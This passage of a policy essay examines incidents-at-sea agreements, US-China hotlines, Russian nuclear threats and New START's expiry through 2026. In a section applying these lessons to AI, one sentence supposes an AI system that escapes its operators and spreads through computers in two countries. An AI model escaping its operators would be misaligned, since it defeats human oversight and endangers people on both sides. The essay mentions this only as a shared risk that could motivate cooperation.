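The agreement sets no fixed distances. The two governments told a joint committee to study them, but its first meeting led instead to a 1973 protocol that banned mock attacks on merchant ships. Fixed distances would have made breaches easier to prove, but they would also have let a captain harass a ship from exactly the limit, and they might have ruled out some of the close surveillance that both navies valued. Because the agreement instead told ships to stay "well clear", the two sides had to argue about each case afterward.

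Captains who share no language can use flags, lights and sounds to announce their next moves. This requires little trust, because the other captain can see within minutes whether the ship did what it signaled. The navies also agreed to test signals beyond the international code, and the U.S. Navy's *United States and Russian Federation Incidents at Sea* (2021) reissued the table of these signals for use with Russian units. Each side must also announce actions that endanger ships or aircraft, as a rule three to five days ahead.

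The two navies handle incidents directly. The US Navy sends its information about an incident to the Soviet naval attaché in Washington, and the Soviet Navy sends its own to the American attaché in Moscow. Delegations from the two navies also meet at least once a year to review the incidents. Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability, because they keep complaints away from diplomats, who might use them to bargain over other issues. The agreement renews itself every three years unless one side gives six months' notice, so neither government has to defend renewing it at a bad moment.

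The agreement sets no limit on the number of ships, their weapons or where on the high seas they may go, so it needs no inspectors. The crew endangered by a breach can see and photograph it. A navy also gains little by cheating, because a rival that has kept the rules has lost no ships or weapons and can go back to its old habits the next day. By contrast, the missile agreements that Nixon and Brezhnev signed at the same summit depended on satellites to count launchers, and undetected cheating could in principle have altered the nuclear balance.

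### How the navies used it

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973, told his team not to brag, not to look for secrets and to accept that the Russians might be right. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts how an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. When Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev demanded to know where it was, Weinel replied that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev ordered breakfast, and from then on told people how honest Weinel was.

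Five months later the Arab-Israeli war brought large American and Soviet fleets into the eastern Mediterranean, where they followed each other at close range while Washington raised its nuclear alert. No encounter between them turned into a fight. The agreement may have helped by discouraging the reckless maneuvers that captains would have tried a few years earlier. But both governments still used their fleets to put pressure on each other, which the agreement did not prohibit, so the danger of moving fleets toward a war remained.

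Better evidence comes from the years after détente, the easing of tensions in the early 1970s, had broken down. In April 1980, four months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, the US Navy sent the landing ship *Harlan County* to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The Americans counted six Soviet violations in eight days, and two more incidents followed. The Pentagon considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, reports that a legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against a delay because the review was the place to seek redress and Moscow might claim that postponing it breached the accord. The delegation went but declined the lavish entertainment outside the capital, and its Soviet hosts kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

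In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet ships tried to interfere with American and Japanese recovery work in the Sea of Japan. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that the Americans told the Soviets to "cut it out" and that they did. American delegates found the Soviets very conciliatory at the next review.

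John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at the yearly meeting, "those practices stopped". The Soviets also objected to how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures.

The overall number of incidents is much weaker evidence. McKinney writes that incidents became far fewer and less severe after 1972, and the Federation of American Scientists quotes Lehman saying in 1985 that they were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. But a total means little unless we know how often the ships met, and it depends on what crews report. In 2022, the U.S. Navy's *Update to Navy-Wide OPTASK Visual Information* warned that commands were underreporting incidents with Russia, which weakened the American position at the reviews. Almost all of this evidence is American. McKinney faults Winkler's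 book for using virtually no Russian sources, so the book cannot show whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault, or whether Moscow meant some incidents as signals.

### Crimea, 1988 and after 2014

The 1972 rules applied only on the high seas. From 1979 the United States ran a more aggressive program of sending warships through waters where it thought coastal states claimed too much control. In February 1988 two American warships sailed close to Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships cross another country's coastal waters peacefully. Soviet ships rammed both of them to reject that claim, so better signals would not have prevented the collisions.

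The yearly review was still useful because naval officers could discuss the problem frankly. That summer a Soviet admiral protested that such operations were "unnecessarily provocative". His American counterpart, Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. The officers could not settle the legal dispute themselves, but their governments did so in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. The Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right provocatively.

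After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, NATO navies sailed more often in the Baltic and Black seas, and Russian forces watched them closely. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) describes more contacts at sea and in the air, and cites evidence that incidents were increasing too. In April 2016 Russian aircraft buzzed the American destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. That month a Russian fighter also rolled around an American reconnaissance plane.

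Winkler called these events "rare hiccups" in a 44-year-old accord. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Countering Russia at Sea* is more critical, arguing that Russia has strayed from the agreement and that in its current form it cannot prevent dangerous encounters. Copp (2016) reported that the navies still held their yearly review even though the US Navy had stopped regular contact with Russia over Crimea. Talking may have limited the damage, but it did not stop the buzzing, which gave Moscow a way to show displeasure at NATO's presence. A government that orders harassment as policy already knows about the incidents raised at such meetings.

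In June 2021 the British destroyer *Defender* passed close to Crimea with journalists on board, and Russian warships and fighters confronted it. Britain has had its own incidents-at-sea agreement with Russia since 1986, and the two navies could have discussed the matter in private, but Anthony and colleagues point out that this would have required the journalists not to report what they had seen. The legal dispute also resembled the one in 1988, since Britain does not accept that the waters off Crimea are Russia's. As of March 2023, the last US–Russian review had taken place in May 2021.

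### How much was due to détente

Bahney and colleagues call the agreement a product of a specific historical moment. Moscow ignored the American approaches of 1968 and negotiated only once relations had improved, and the agreement was one of several signed at a summit that both leaders wanted to succeed. Détente therefore explains much of why the agreement exists. It may also explain part of the fall in incidents in the 1970s, since captains had less reason to harass the other side's ships while their leaders were seeking better relations. Soviet officers were also gaining experience and might have become more careful without any rules.

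Détente cannot explain why the reviews continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, or why Soviet ships stopped harassing the recovery operation in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War. This suggests that the two countries needed good relations to sign the agreement but not to keep it working, at least when they were not disputing the waters where their ships met.

The Soviet Navy also had its own reasons to protect the agreement. Captain Edward Melanson of the American delegation thought the Soviets valued it politically because it set their navy apart from the other services. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* makes the same point, noting that the Red Army had no such relationship with its American counterpart, and cites this as a reason not to give China's navy similar standing. An agreement lasts longer when people inside each government would lose something if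 it ended.

### Which conditions would hold for AI

The agreement worked best when both sides were equally exposed to the danger, when the victim could see a breach, and when politicians left the matter to professionals. Vladimir Putin has proposed a similar agreement for what he calls the information space, but Bahney and colleagues think the model fits cyberspace badly for three reasons. Hackers always operate on somebody's network inside some country's territory, so cyberspace has no equivalent of the high seas. Two intruders who meet on the same network are unlikely to harm each other. The main American complaint is that Russia tolerates criminal hackers, which is a policy rather than an accident.

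Incidents involving AI systems raise some of the same problems. Both countries would be equally exposed to a system that escaped its operators and spread through computers in both. Exposure would not be equal if one government believed that the other's accidents would hurt only the other, or if it was behind in AI and feared delay more than disaster.

The bigger difficulty is that AI accidents are less visible than collisions at sea. Both crews know when ships collide, but an accident in a company's data center or a secret military test may have witnesses on only one side, and they have reasons to keep quiet. A yearly review would have little to discuss unless each government reported its own failures, and the 1972 agreement never depended on such reports. It would also be difficult to keep politicians out, because private companies run many of the systems and no military service on either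 side has the authority over them that an admiral has over a fleet.

The AI case closest to those the 1972 agreement addressed is a meeting at sea between vessels steered by software, because the other crew can still see and record what happens. The agreement does not cover even this case, because it defines a warship as having a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline, and counts only "manned" aircraft. Rewriting the definitions would be fairly easy. Replacing the duty to instruct commanding officers in the rules would be harder, since each navy would have to convince the other that its software follows them.

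## China and unanswered military hotlines

In 1998, the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which set up regular meetings between their militaries to discuss safety at sea and in the air. It did not contain rules of conduct like those the American and Soviet navies adopted in 1972. The two governments also set up a hotline between their presidents that year and one between their defense ministries, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. Chinese officials have repeatedly suspended the meetings and left calls unanswered, often when relations were at their worst and the Americans most wanted to talk.

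Unlike the American and Soviet navies, which met in many seas, American and Chinese forces meet mostly near China, where American planes gather intelligence and American warships sail through waters that China claims. Making those encounters safer mainly helps the United States, which has sent its forces there.

### Seat belts for speeders

Defense Priorities (2023), an American think tank, reports that Chinese strategists see crisis management as "giving seatbelts to speeders". American commanders can operate close to China with less worry if they know that a phone call can keep an accident from escalating, and they may stay further away if they do not know how an accident would end.

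International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) draws on interviews with Chinese experts, most of whom had worked for government or military think tanks. It concludes that Washington wants safer encounters so that its forces can operate in a more predictable environment, while Beijing avoids giving American forces too much clarity because it wants to discourage them from operating near China.

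Chinese officials make a related argument in public, that it would be safest for the flights not to take place. After a Chinese fighter made what the White House called a dangerous intercept in August 2014, defense ministry spokesman Yang Yujun said the best course was for the United States to "reduce or halt close surveillance of China", according to MPR News' *China warns U.S. over surveillance flights* (2014). When Americans complained about another intercept in May 2023, the foreign ministry again demanded an end to the flights, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

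Chinese leaders suspect that Americans want hotlines so they can avoid the consequences of a provocation, according to Fortune (2023). RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore, adds that they may see talks about safety as accepting the American presence. It also cites the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military text that suggests using unavoidable crises for political ends. A leader who follows that advice might think that answering the phone too early gives up the initiative.

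The seat-belt phrase and the Crisis Group's conclusion are both outsiders' summaries of Chinese thinking. Officials in Beijing openly say that they want the flights to stop, but not that they want them to be dangerous. Schelling would have expected this silence, so it is weak evidence about whether they want the danger.

Some Chinese experts want better crisis management. The Crisis Group names several, including Zhang Tuosheng, who used the title of a 2021 article to call it the most urgent task in China's security relations with the United States and Japan. Hu Bo published proposals for improving maritime crisis management the same year. A commentary published by RSIS (2024) urged China to promote and improve its crisis management mechanisms with the United States, partly because their forces meet so often at sea. People who want American forces to leave can still think China needs a working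 phone line while those forces are there.

### Calls refused and answered, 1999–2024

In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called an accident. President Jiang Zemin refused to take Bill Clinton's call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to War on the Rocks.

On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. War on the Rocks reports that China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to respond to the Americans. Michael Green, a former White House official, recalls in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Chinese President Jiang Zemin without success.

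The U.S. Institute of Peace (2019) blames both governments for turning the collision into a crisis. Washington sent three destroyers to the South China Sea and Bush issued a strongly worded statement, while Beijing was slow to release the crew. The fatal collision did not deter the United States for long, as it resumed its surveillance flights in May.

In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached two more agreements, one on announcing major military activities and the other on rules for encounters at sea and in the air (U.S. Pacific Command, *US, China Agree on Military Protocols*, 2014). The rules are not legally binding. The Crisis Group expects that attempts to make them binding will fail because China has less interest than the United States in safe encounters.

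The best case for the hotline comes from the autumn of 2020, when Beijing misread a series of American actions as preparations for an attack on its outposts in the South China Sea. American officials used defense channels to say that no attack was planned. Chinese officers took the call, and the message helped calm the situation. The Crisis Group credits the Defense Telephone Link with an important role in preventing a crisis.

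In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Beijing responded with military exercises and suspended military contacts, according to the Federal Times. The South China Morning Post reports that the suspension included the MMCA meetings.

In February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined. Its defense ministry later said that the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. In June, Austin got only a brief exchange with Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, at a dinner in Singapore, according to The Express Tribune.

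Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2023 to resume military talks. The following May, Austin met the next Chinese defense minister, Dong Jun, for over an hour. Teng and Abbugao (2024) report that Austin expected calls between military commanders to resume within months and welcomed plans for a working group on crisis communications.

### When refusing a hotline deters

The critical-risk formula shows when the seat-belt argument would work. Suppose a year of surveillance flights is worth 10 to the United States and a serious clash would mean a loss of 990 for each country. As in the earlier example, America's critical risk is 1%. A hotline cannot stop two planes from hitting each other, but it may prevent a collision from becoming a serious clash. Suppose it halves the chance of that escalation, from 10% to 5%.

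| Chance of a collision in a year | Risk of a clash without a hotline | Risk with a hotline | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | Flies either way |
| 15% | 1.5% | 0.75% | Flies only with a hotline |
| 30% | 3% | 1.5% | Stops either way |

In this example, refusing the hotline deters the United States only when the yearly chance of a collision is between 10% and 20%. Below that range, the flights continue and refusal doubles the risk for both countries. At a 5% chance of collision, refusal adds about 2.5 a year to China's expected losses (0.25% of 990) without reducing flights.

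The real chance of a collision is probably well below 10%. The Crisis Group counted no major incident between 2001 and 2022, and the 2001 collision is the only fatal one in the 28 years since the MMCA was signed, a rate of about 4% a year. That estimate is crude because it rests on a single event, and the danger probably varied from year to year.

China can raise the chance of a collision by flying dangerously. In October 2023 Ely Ratner, an American assistant secretary of defense, accused Beijing of doing this on purpose to "coerce a change in lawful US operational activity", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2023). He described an armed Chinese fighter that flew within 30 feet of an American aircraft for more than 15 minutes. Refusing a hotline helps Beijing most when its pilots also fly this way, because dangerous flying makes collisions more likely and the lack of a hotline makes each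 one more likely to escalate.

Ratner replied that the United States "will not be deterred, or coerced". If that is right, the table understates America's critical risk. Giving way under pressure could also lead allies to doubt American protection. As in the earlier example, a harm of 20 from yielding would raise the critical risk to 3%. Without a hotline, the United States would then stop flying only if the chance of a collision exceeded 30% a year. Ratner's figure of nearly 300 risky intercepts in about two years, including those against allies, shows that the planes kept flying through more than a year of suspended contacts. It does not show whether they would have flown more often with the lines open.

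Refusal should work better against missions that matter less. If the flights were worth only 3, America's critical risk would be about 0.3%. At a 5% chance of collision, the United States would continue the flights only if it had a hotline. An ally that sends one ship as a gesture may be in this position, but the American military considers its flights near China important.

The seat-belt argument also covers a gradual effect that the table omits. If the hotline halves the risk of each flight and the United States responds by flying twice as often, the total risk returns to its old level and China has twice as many planes near its coast. Beijing would then have good reason to refuse the hotline. But there is little evidence that the hotline much affects the number of flights, which also depends on how many aircraft the United States has and how much it wants to know about the Chinese military.

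Americans can take the lack of a hotline into account only if they know about it before they decide to fly. When Beijing declined Austin's call in 2023, the US had already shot down the balloon, so the refusal could affect only later decisions. When Beijing fears an attack, as it did in 2020, the lack of a hotline also makes China more likely to act on a false alarm.

### Slow decisions, blame and bargaining

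The simplest alternative explanation is that the Chinese system is slow. Senior leaders decide together and closely control contacts with the United States, so a general cannot take a call and respond without approval. The Crisis Group thinks this makes quick communication difficult even when nobody is deliberately withholding it. In Senate testimony after the balloon incident, Ratner called the difficulty of reaching Chinese commanders "really dangerous".

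Officers may also leave calls unanswered because they fear blame. According to the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, Chinese officials are reluctant to pass bad news upward, and American leaders may misread slow replies. A commander whose pilot has just caused a collision has reason to find out what happened, and what his superiors want to hear, before he speaks to a foreign officer. This explanation fits the 12-hour wait in 2001 well, but not the refusal in 2023, because the Chinese ministry said publicly that it had declined the call and why.

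Beijing also uses military contacts as a bargaining chip, a form of linkage. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) identifies suspensions in 1995–96, 1999 and 2001, each during a dispute with Washington. American officials suggested that Beijing used Pelosi's 2022 visit as a convenient excuse to cut ties already strained by sanctions and other disputes. In November 2024, weeks after Washington approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, Dong declined to meet Austin, the first breakdown in the talks in a year (Robertson, 2024, *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*).

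This pattern fits bargaining better than a steady policy of uncertainty. If Beijing mainly wanted American pilots to feel unsafe, it would have had little reason to sign agreements in 1998, 2008 and 2014, or to restore contacts whenever relations improved. Both make sense if it wanted channels it could later suspend. Suspending talks can therefore be worth the added danger even if it stops no flights. In the first row of the table, suspension is worthwhile if Beijing expects it to bring gains of more than about 2.5 a year on Taiwan or sanctions.

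The explanations can all be true at once. An official who doubts that a hotline helps China has little reason to speed up a slow system, and a leader who wants to show displeasure gives up little by canceling a meeting that his strategists never valued.

### The 2026 memorandum

Military contacts improved again in Donald Trump's second term. In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that he and Dong had agreed to set up channels to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems, according to The Watch. By July 2026 a Pentagon official was calling communication between the two militaries "stronger than it has been in years", Robson (2026) reported. The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, speaking at the same event as the official, welcomed the improvement but listed Taiwan first among four red lines that Washington should not challenge.

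After Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the Chinese and US militaries agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to *Urgent* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The Chinese statement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The leaders also agreed on a separate channel for incidents involving AI.

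The crisis-communications working group held its fourth meeting in Washington on November 2 and 3. The Americans said the group discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). In Xinhua's bilingual record of a November 13 briefing (2026), a Chinese spokesman spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but did not mention a signing.

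Two days later Tserkovny (2026), in the Russian magazine *Profil*, relayed a South China Morning Post report that the two sides were still negotiating and hoped to finish before a summit in Shenzhen. Unnamed sources blamed the slow progress on disagreements within the American administration. As far as public reports show, the two militaries had not signed the memorandum by early December 2026.

If those sources are right, China's dislike of hotlines does not explain this delay. The Washington Times (2020) reported that some American specialists and officials had doubts of their own, fearing that new crisis lines to China could become tools of attack or deception. An officer who receives a reassuring call in a crisis has to decide whether the caller is clearing up a mistake or buying time.

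Another hotline would not by itself solve the main problem of unanswered calls, since China already had one when it declined Austin's call. In 2022 the Crisis Group doubted that more hotlines would help much and suggested shortening the notice and response times on the Defense Telephone Link instead. A deadline for answering would at least make a refusal an open breach of the memorandum, which would make silence harder to use in bargaining.

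## Russia's nuclear threats and the end of New START

China could ignore American calls without breaking many commitments, because the two militaries had agreed only to meetings, phone lines and non-binding rules. Russia had accepted far stricter duties under New START, which took effect on February 5, 2011. The treaty required Russia and the United States to limit their long-range nuclear weapons, admit each other's inspectors to their bases and report when missiles moved. Although New START was an arms control treaty, its inspections and reports also worked like a risk-reduction agreement, because they made each side less likely to misjudge the other.

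Russia stopped most of its cooperation under New START during its war in Ukraine, while Vladimir Putin was using the fear of nuclear war to deter Western countries from helping Ukraine. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, and no treaty has replaced it.

### How the treaty worked

Each country could deploy up to 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers, carrying up to 1,550 warheads. It could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, so the real arsenals could be somewhat larger than the warhead limit suggests.

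Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so the treaty relied on on-site inspections to check those. Each side could make 18 inspections a year, according to the *New START fact sheet* (2021) from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes the inspections that checked warheads, which each side could make up to ten times a year. The host declared how many warheads were on each deployed missile at the base, and then the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads.

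Random checks of individual missiles are much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. If 20% of missiles carried an undeclared warhead, ten random checks would have about an 89% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If only 5% did, the chance would be about 40%.

The two governments also exchanged data twice a year, and U.S. State Department slides list 43 types of notification, including those for missile movements, flight tests and new weapons. A commission met at least twice a year to deal with complaints, as the two navies did under the 1972 agreement.

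### From the alert order to the Oreshnik missile

When Putin announced the invasion on February 24, 2022, he warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. Three days later, on television, he ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special mode of combat duty". Outsiders knew of no alert level by that name, and American officials saw little change in the forces. The Pentagon did not change its own alert level and postponed a missile test so that Moscow would not misread it. Unlike Nixon, who moved his forces in 1969 without explaining why, Putin made a public threat and seems to have moved very little.

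On September 21, 2022, with his army retreating, Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means and said he was not bluffing. Nine days later he claimed four Ukrainian regions as Russian, including land that Ukraine's army held, so on paper the threat covered much of the battlefield. William Burns, then the CIA director, said in 2024 that there had been a genuine risk that autumn that Russia would use a short-range nuclear weapon.

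Russian officials kept talking to the Americans throughout. The two defense ministers spoke twice by telephone in October 2022, and CIA director William Burns met the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service in Ankara in November. Russia wanted the United States to withhold particular weapons from Ukraine, so it had to explain its objections, whereas China could show that it wanted American pilots to leave by not answering calls.

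In September 2024 Putin said that if Western countries let Ukraine fire their long-range missiles into Russia, NATO would be at war with Russia. Two months later President Joe Biden let Ukraine do so with ATACMS, an American ballistic missile. On November 19, the day Ukraine first used it inside Russia, Putin signed a revised nuclear doctrine. The 2020 version had allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened the existence of the state. The new one allows it when such an attack creates a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or its ally Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack by both. On November 21 Russia struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that can carry nuclear warheads but carried none in this attack.

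Moscow alone decides what counts as "critical", so the doctrine is the sort of vague threat that Schelling thought looks like a bluff. In 2022, US officials worried less about Russia's official thresholds than about not knowing what Putin would do if his army collapsed. That danger is closer to the failure of self-control that Pauly and McDermott describe.

### What the threats achieved

Western governments eventually sent most of the weapons they had first refused to send.

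| Step | Date | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launchers arrive | June 2022 | 4 |
| First German-made Leopard 2 tanks arrive | February 2023 | 12 |
| Ukraine first uses ATACMS, on its own territory | October 2023 | 20 |
| First F-16 fighters arrive | August 2024 | 29 |
| Ukraine first fires ATACMS into Russia | November 2024 | 33 |

Keir Giles argued in *Russian Nuclear Intimidation*, a Chatham House paper of March 2023, that Russia's nuclear threats had worked very well. He counted it as a major success for Russian messaging that Western leaders had cited the danger of uncontrolled escalation as a reason to withhold weapons from Ukraine. For example, in July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, explained the refusal to send ATACMS by saying that Washington did not want to head toward a third world war.

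Janice Gross Stein reached a less gloomy conclusion in *Escalation Management in Ukraine*, published the same year in the *Texas National Security Review*. She started from Schelling's idea of the "threat that leaves something to chance" and described American policy as "learning by doing". Washington could not know Russia's real limits in advance, so it sent heavier weapons in stages and watched how Russia reacted. On this view, part of the delay came from having to learn those limits, though Ukrainians bore most of the consequences.

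Both can be right. Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that Russia means its warnings, and that if it does, crossing a red line has a 50% chance of starting a nuclear war. The first crossing then carries a 5% risk. If no war follows, they should lower their estimate, and the next crossing carries a risk of about 2.6%. After three crossings without a nuclear war, the risk of a fourth is about 0.7%. A government with a critical risk of 2% would refuse to cross the first line, even though it would cross the fourth, and so might never discover that the threat was empty.

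A state facing nuclear threats can test them with less risk by starting with something smaller or letting a bolder ally go first. Britain promised Ukraine tanks before Germany or the United States did, and sent long-range missiles five months before Ukraine used ATACMS. Crossing one red line safely shows only in part whether the next is safe to cross. Russia's restraint over tanks is little evidence of what it would do if it were about to lose Crimea.

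Fear doesn't explain the whole delay. Pilots needed training, stocks were limited, and Congress held up American aid for months in the winter of 2023–24. We also don't know what Western governments would have done if Putin had made no threats. NATO sent no combat troops, which was probably the restraint that helped Russia most, but Russia's nuclear arsenal alone might have ensured that, in line with the stability–instability paradox.

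The threats did much less to force concessions. Ukraine kept fighting for the annexed regions, and Russian troops left the city of Kherson six weeks after Putin declared it Russian. Ukrainian forces entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and damaged long-range bombers with drones in June 2025. Finland and Sweden joined NATO. This pattern fits Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's argument in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons help states deter attacks but rarely help them extract concessions.

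Putin's nuclear threats mostly gained him time, which Russia could use to fortify its positions before the tanks arrived and to prepare for F-16s. The threats caused less delay as the other side got used to them.

### Which parts lasted longest

Russia withdrew from its nuclear agreements with the United States in pieces.

| Arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Both sides paused them in 2020 because of the pandemic; Russia blocked their return in August 2022 |
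| Consultative commission | Russia postponed the November 2022 session and then refused to meet |
| Treaty data and notifications | Russia stopped them on February 28, 2023; the United States stopped its data in March and its notifications in June |
| Limits on weapons | Russia said it would keep to them; they expired on February 5, 2026 |
| Launch notifications | Russia said in 2023 that it would continue them under a separate 1988 agreement |

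The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New START Fact Sheet* gives the dates of the first two steps. Sources differ on when Russia suspended the treaty because Putin announced the suspension in a speech on February 21, 2023, and the formal notice reached Washington a week later. The United States considered the suspension legally invalid.

Putin complained in that speech that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear bases while helping Ukraine to attack them. Ukrainian drones had hit a bomber base at Engels two months earlier, so the complaint was more than a pretext. But Moscow also tied the treaty to the wider war. Washington offered talks on a successor "without preconditions", and Russia reportedly declined that December, according to NTI. Russian officials said they could not discuss arms control separately from American support for Ukraine.

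Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and Russia notify each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile and say where it will take off and land. Russia even gave some notice of the Oreshnik launch, which the agreement does not cover because of the missile's shorter range. The Kremlin said it had sent Washington an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch.

Putin benefited from fear of what he might decide to do over Ukraine. He gained nothing from the risk that an American officer might mistake a Russian test for an attack. Such a mistake could have destroyed Russia, and the risk of one would not have slowed tank deliveries to Ukraine. Warning the United States before tests removed that risk without easing the fear over Ukraine. The warnings also cost almost nothing, admitted no foreigners to Russian bases, and brought American warnings in return.

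Russia was willing to keep the limits for similar reasons. New START covered only long-range weapons, while any nuclear strike in Ukraine would probably have used a short-range one. The limits also restrained the United States while Russia was paying for a war. Putin could therefore stay within every limit in the treaty and go on threatening Ukraine.

Washington could no longer confirm that Putin was observing New START's limits. The U.S. State Department judged with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. Inspections would have been most likely to miss small excesses, so resuming them would have reduced the doubt without ending it.

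### The offer to keep the limits, and the expiry

On September 22, 2025, Putin proposed that Russia and the United States keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired. The offer included no verification (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*). Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but in an interview published in January 2026 he told *The New York Times*, "If it expires, it expires" (quoted by NTI). The Russian foreign ministry said on February 4, 2026, that it had received no formal answer.

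The treaty ended the next day. *New START* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the two countries faced no binding limits on their nuclear forces for the first time in decades. Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty. His administration wanted it to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to deal with China's growing arsenal, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026). China refused to join, saying the two larger powers should make cuts first.

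Russia's desire to frighten its opponents only partly explains the expiry of New START. Russia had wrecked the verification, but the United States let the limits lapse. Washington had reasons to refuse a freeze without inspectors, which would have required it to trust Moscow's word and would have left out the weapons that worried it most. Rose Gottemoeller, who had led the American negotiators on the treaty, thought refusing was more dangerous. She told senators that if both sides began adding warheads to their missiles, Russia could quickly pull ahead.

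The remaining limits are informal. Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament on February 11 that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month understanding to observe the limits, which the Kremlin confirmed and American officials did not. In August the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* (2026) reported that Washington had declined a dialogue under current conditions. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on September 28 that talks on a replacement should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026).

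### The Shenzhen declaration

Xi Jinping, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026, and issued a joint statement, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). In the last of its four points, the leaders reaffirm that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries "will conduct a dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

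Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Russia and the other four permanent members of the UN Security Council endorsed that statement on January 3, 2022. Eight weeks later, Putin ordered Russia's nuclear forces on alert, which shows that a government can endorse the principle and still threaten nuclear war.

The three countries had not jointly promised a dialogue before, but they set no timetable or agenda and named no negotiators. The leaders announced no talks on reducing arsenals, did not mention New START's limits, and left out launch notifications, which China could have agreed to without accepting any limit on its weapons. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) criticizes the leaders for naming none of the wars then under way, including the one in Ukraine.

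They also left out AI. Eight days earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear* (2026) had relayed a South China Morning Post report that negotiators were focusing on limits for AI in nuclear command because Ukraine and Korea had proved too hard. Trump said afterward that he and Xi agreed AI guardrails were good. No public source explains why the subject dropped out of the text, or which government, if any, objected.

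Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would force countries to comply with it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Sputnik's *International Security Largely Depends on Russia, China, US* (2026) reported that he said of relations with the United States in general that agreements that are hard to implement are better than none. He hoped the three leaders would meet again but said no one knew what would happen next.

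## Tariffs, rare earths and AI chips as bargaining levers, 2025–2026

On November 19, 2026, the day Trump, Xi and Putin issued their declaration in Shenzhen, an American rule took effect that makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced AI chips abroad, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). For most of the previous two years, Washington and Beijing had used tariffs, minerals and chips to get concessions from each other.

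The two governments shared the risk of a break in trade that would close factories in both countries, though neither was threatening war. Each tried to convince the other that it could endure more disruption. Schelling expected governments to keep quiet about such strategies, but the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, explained his on television.

### Up to 145%

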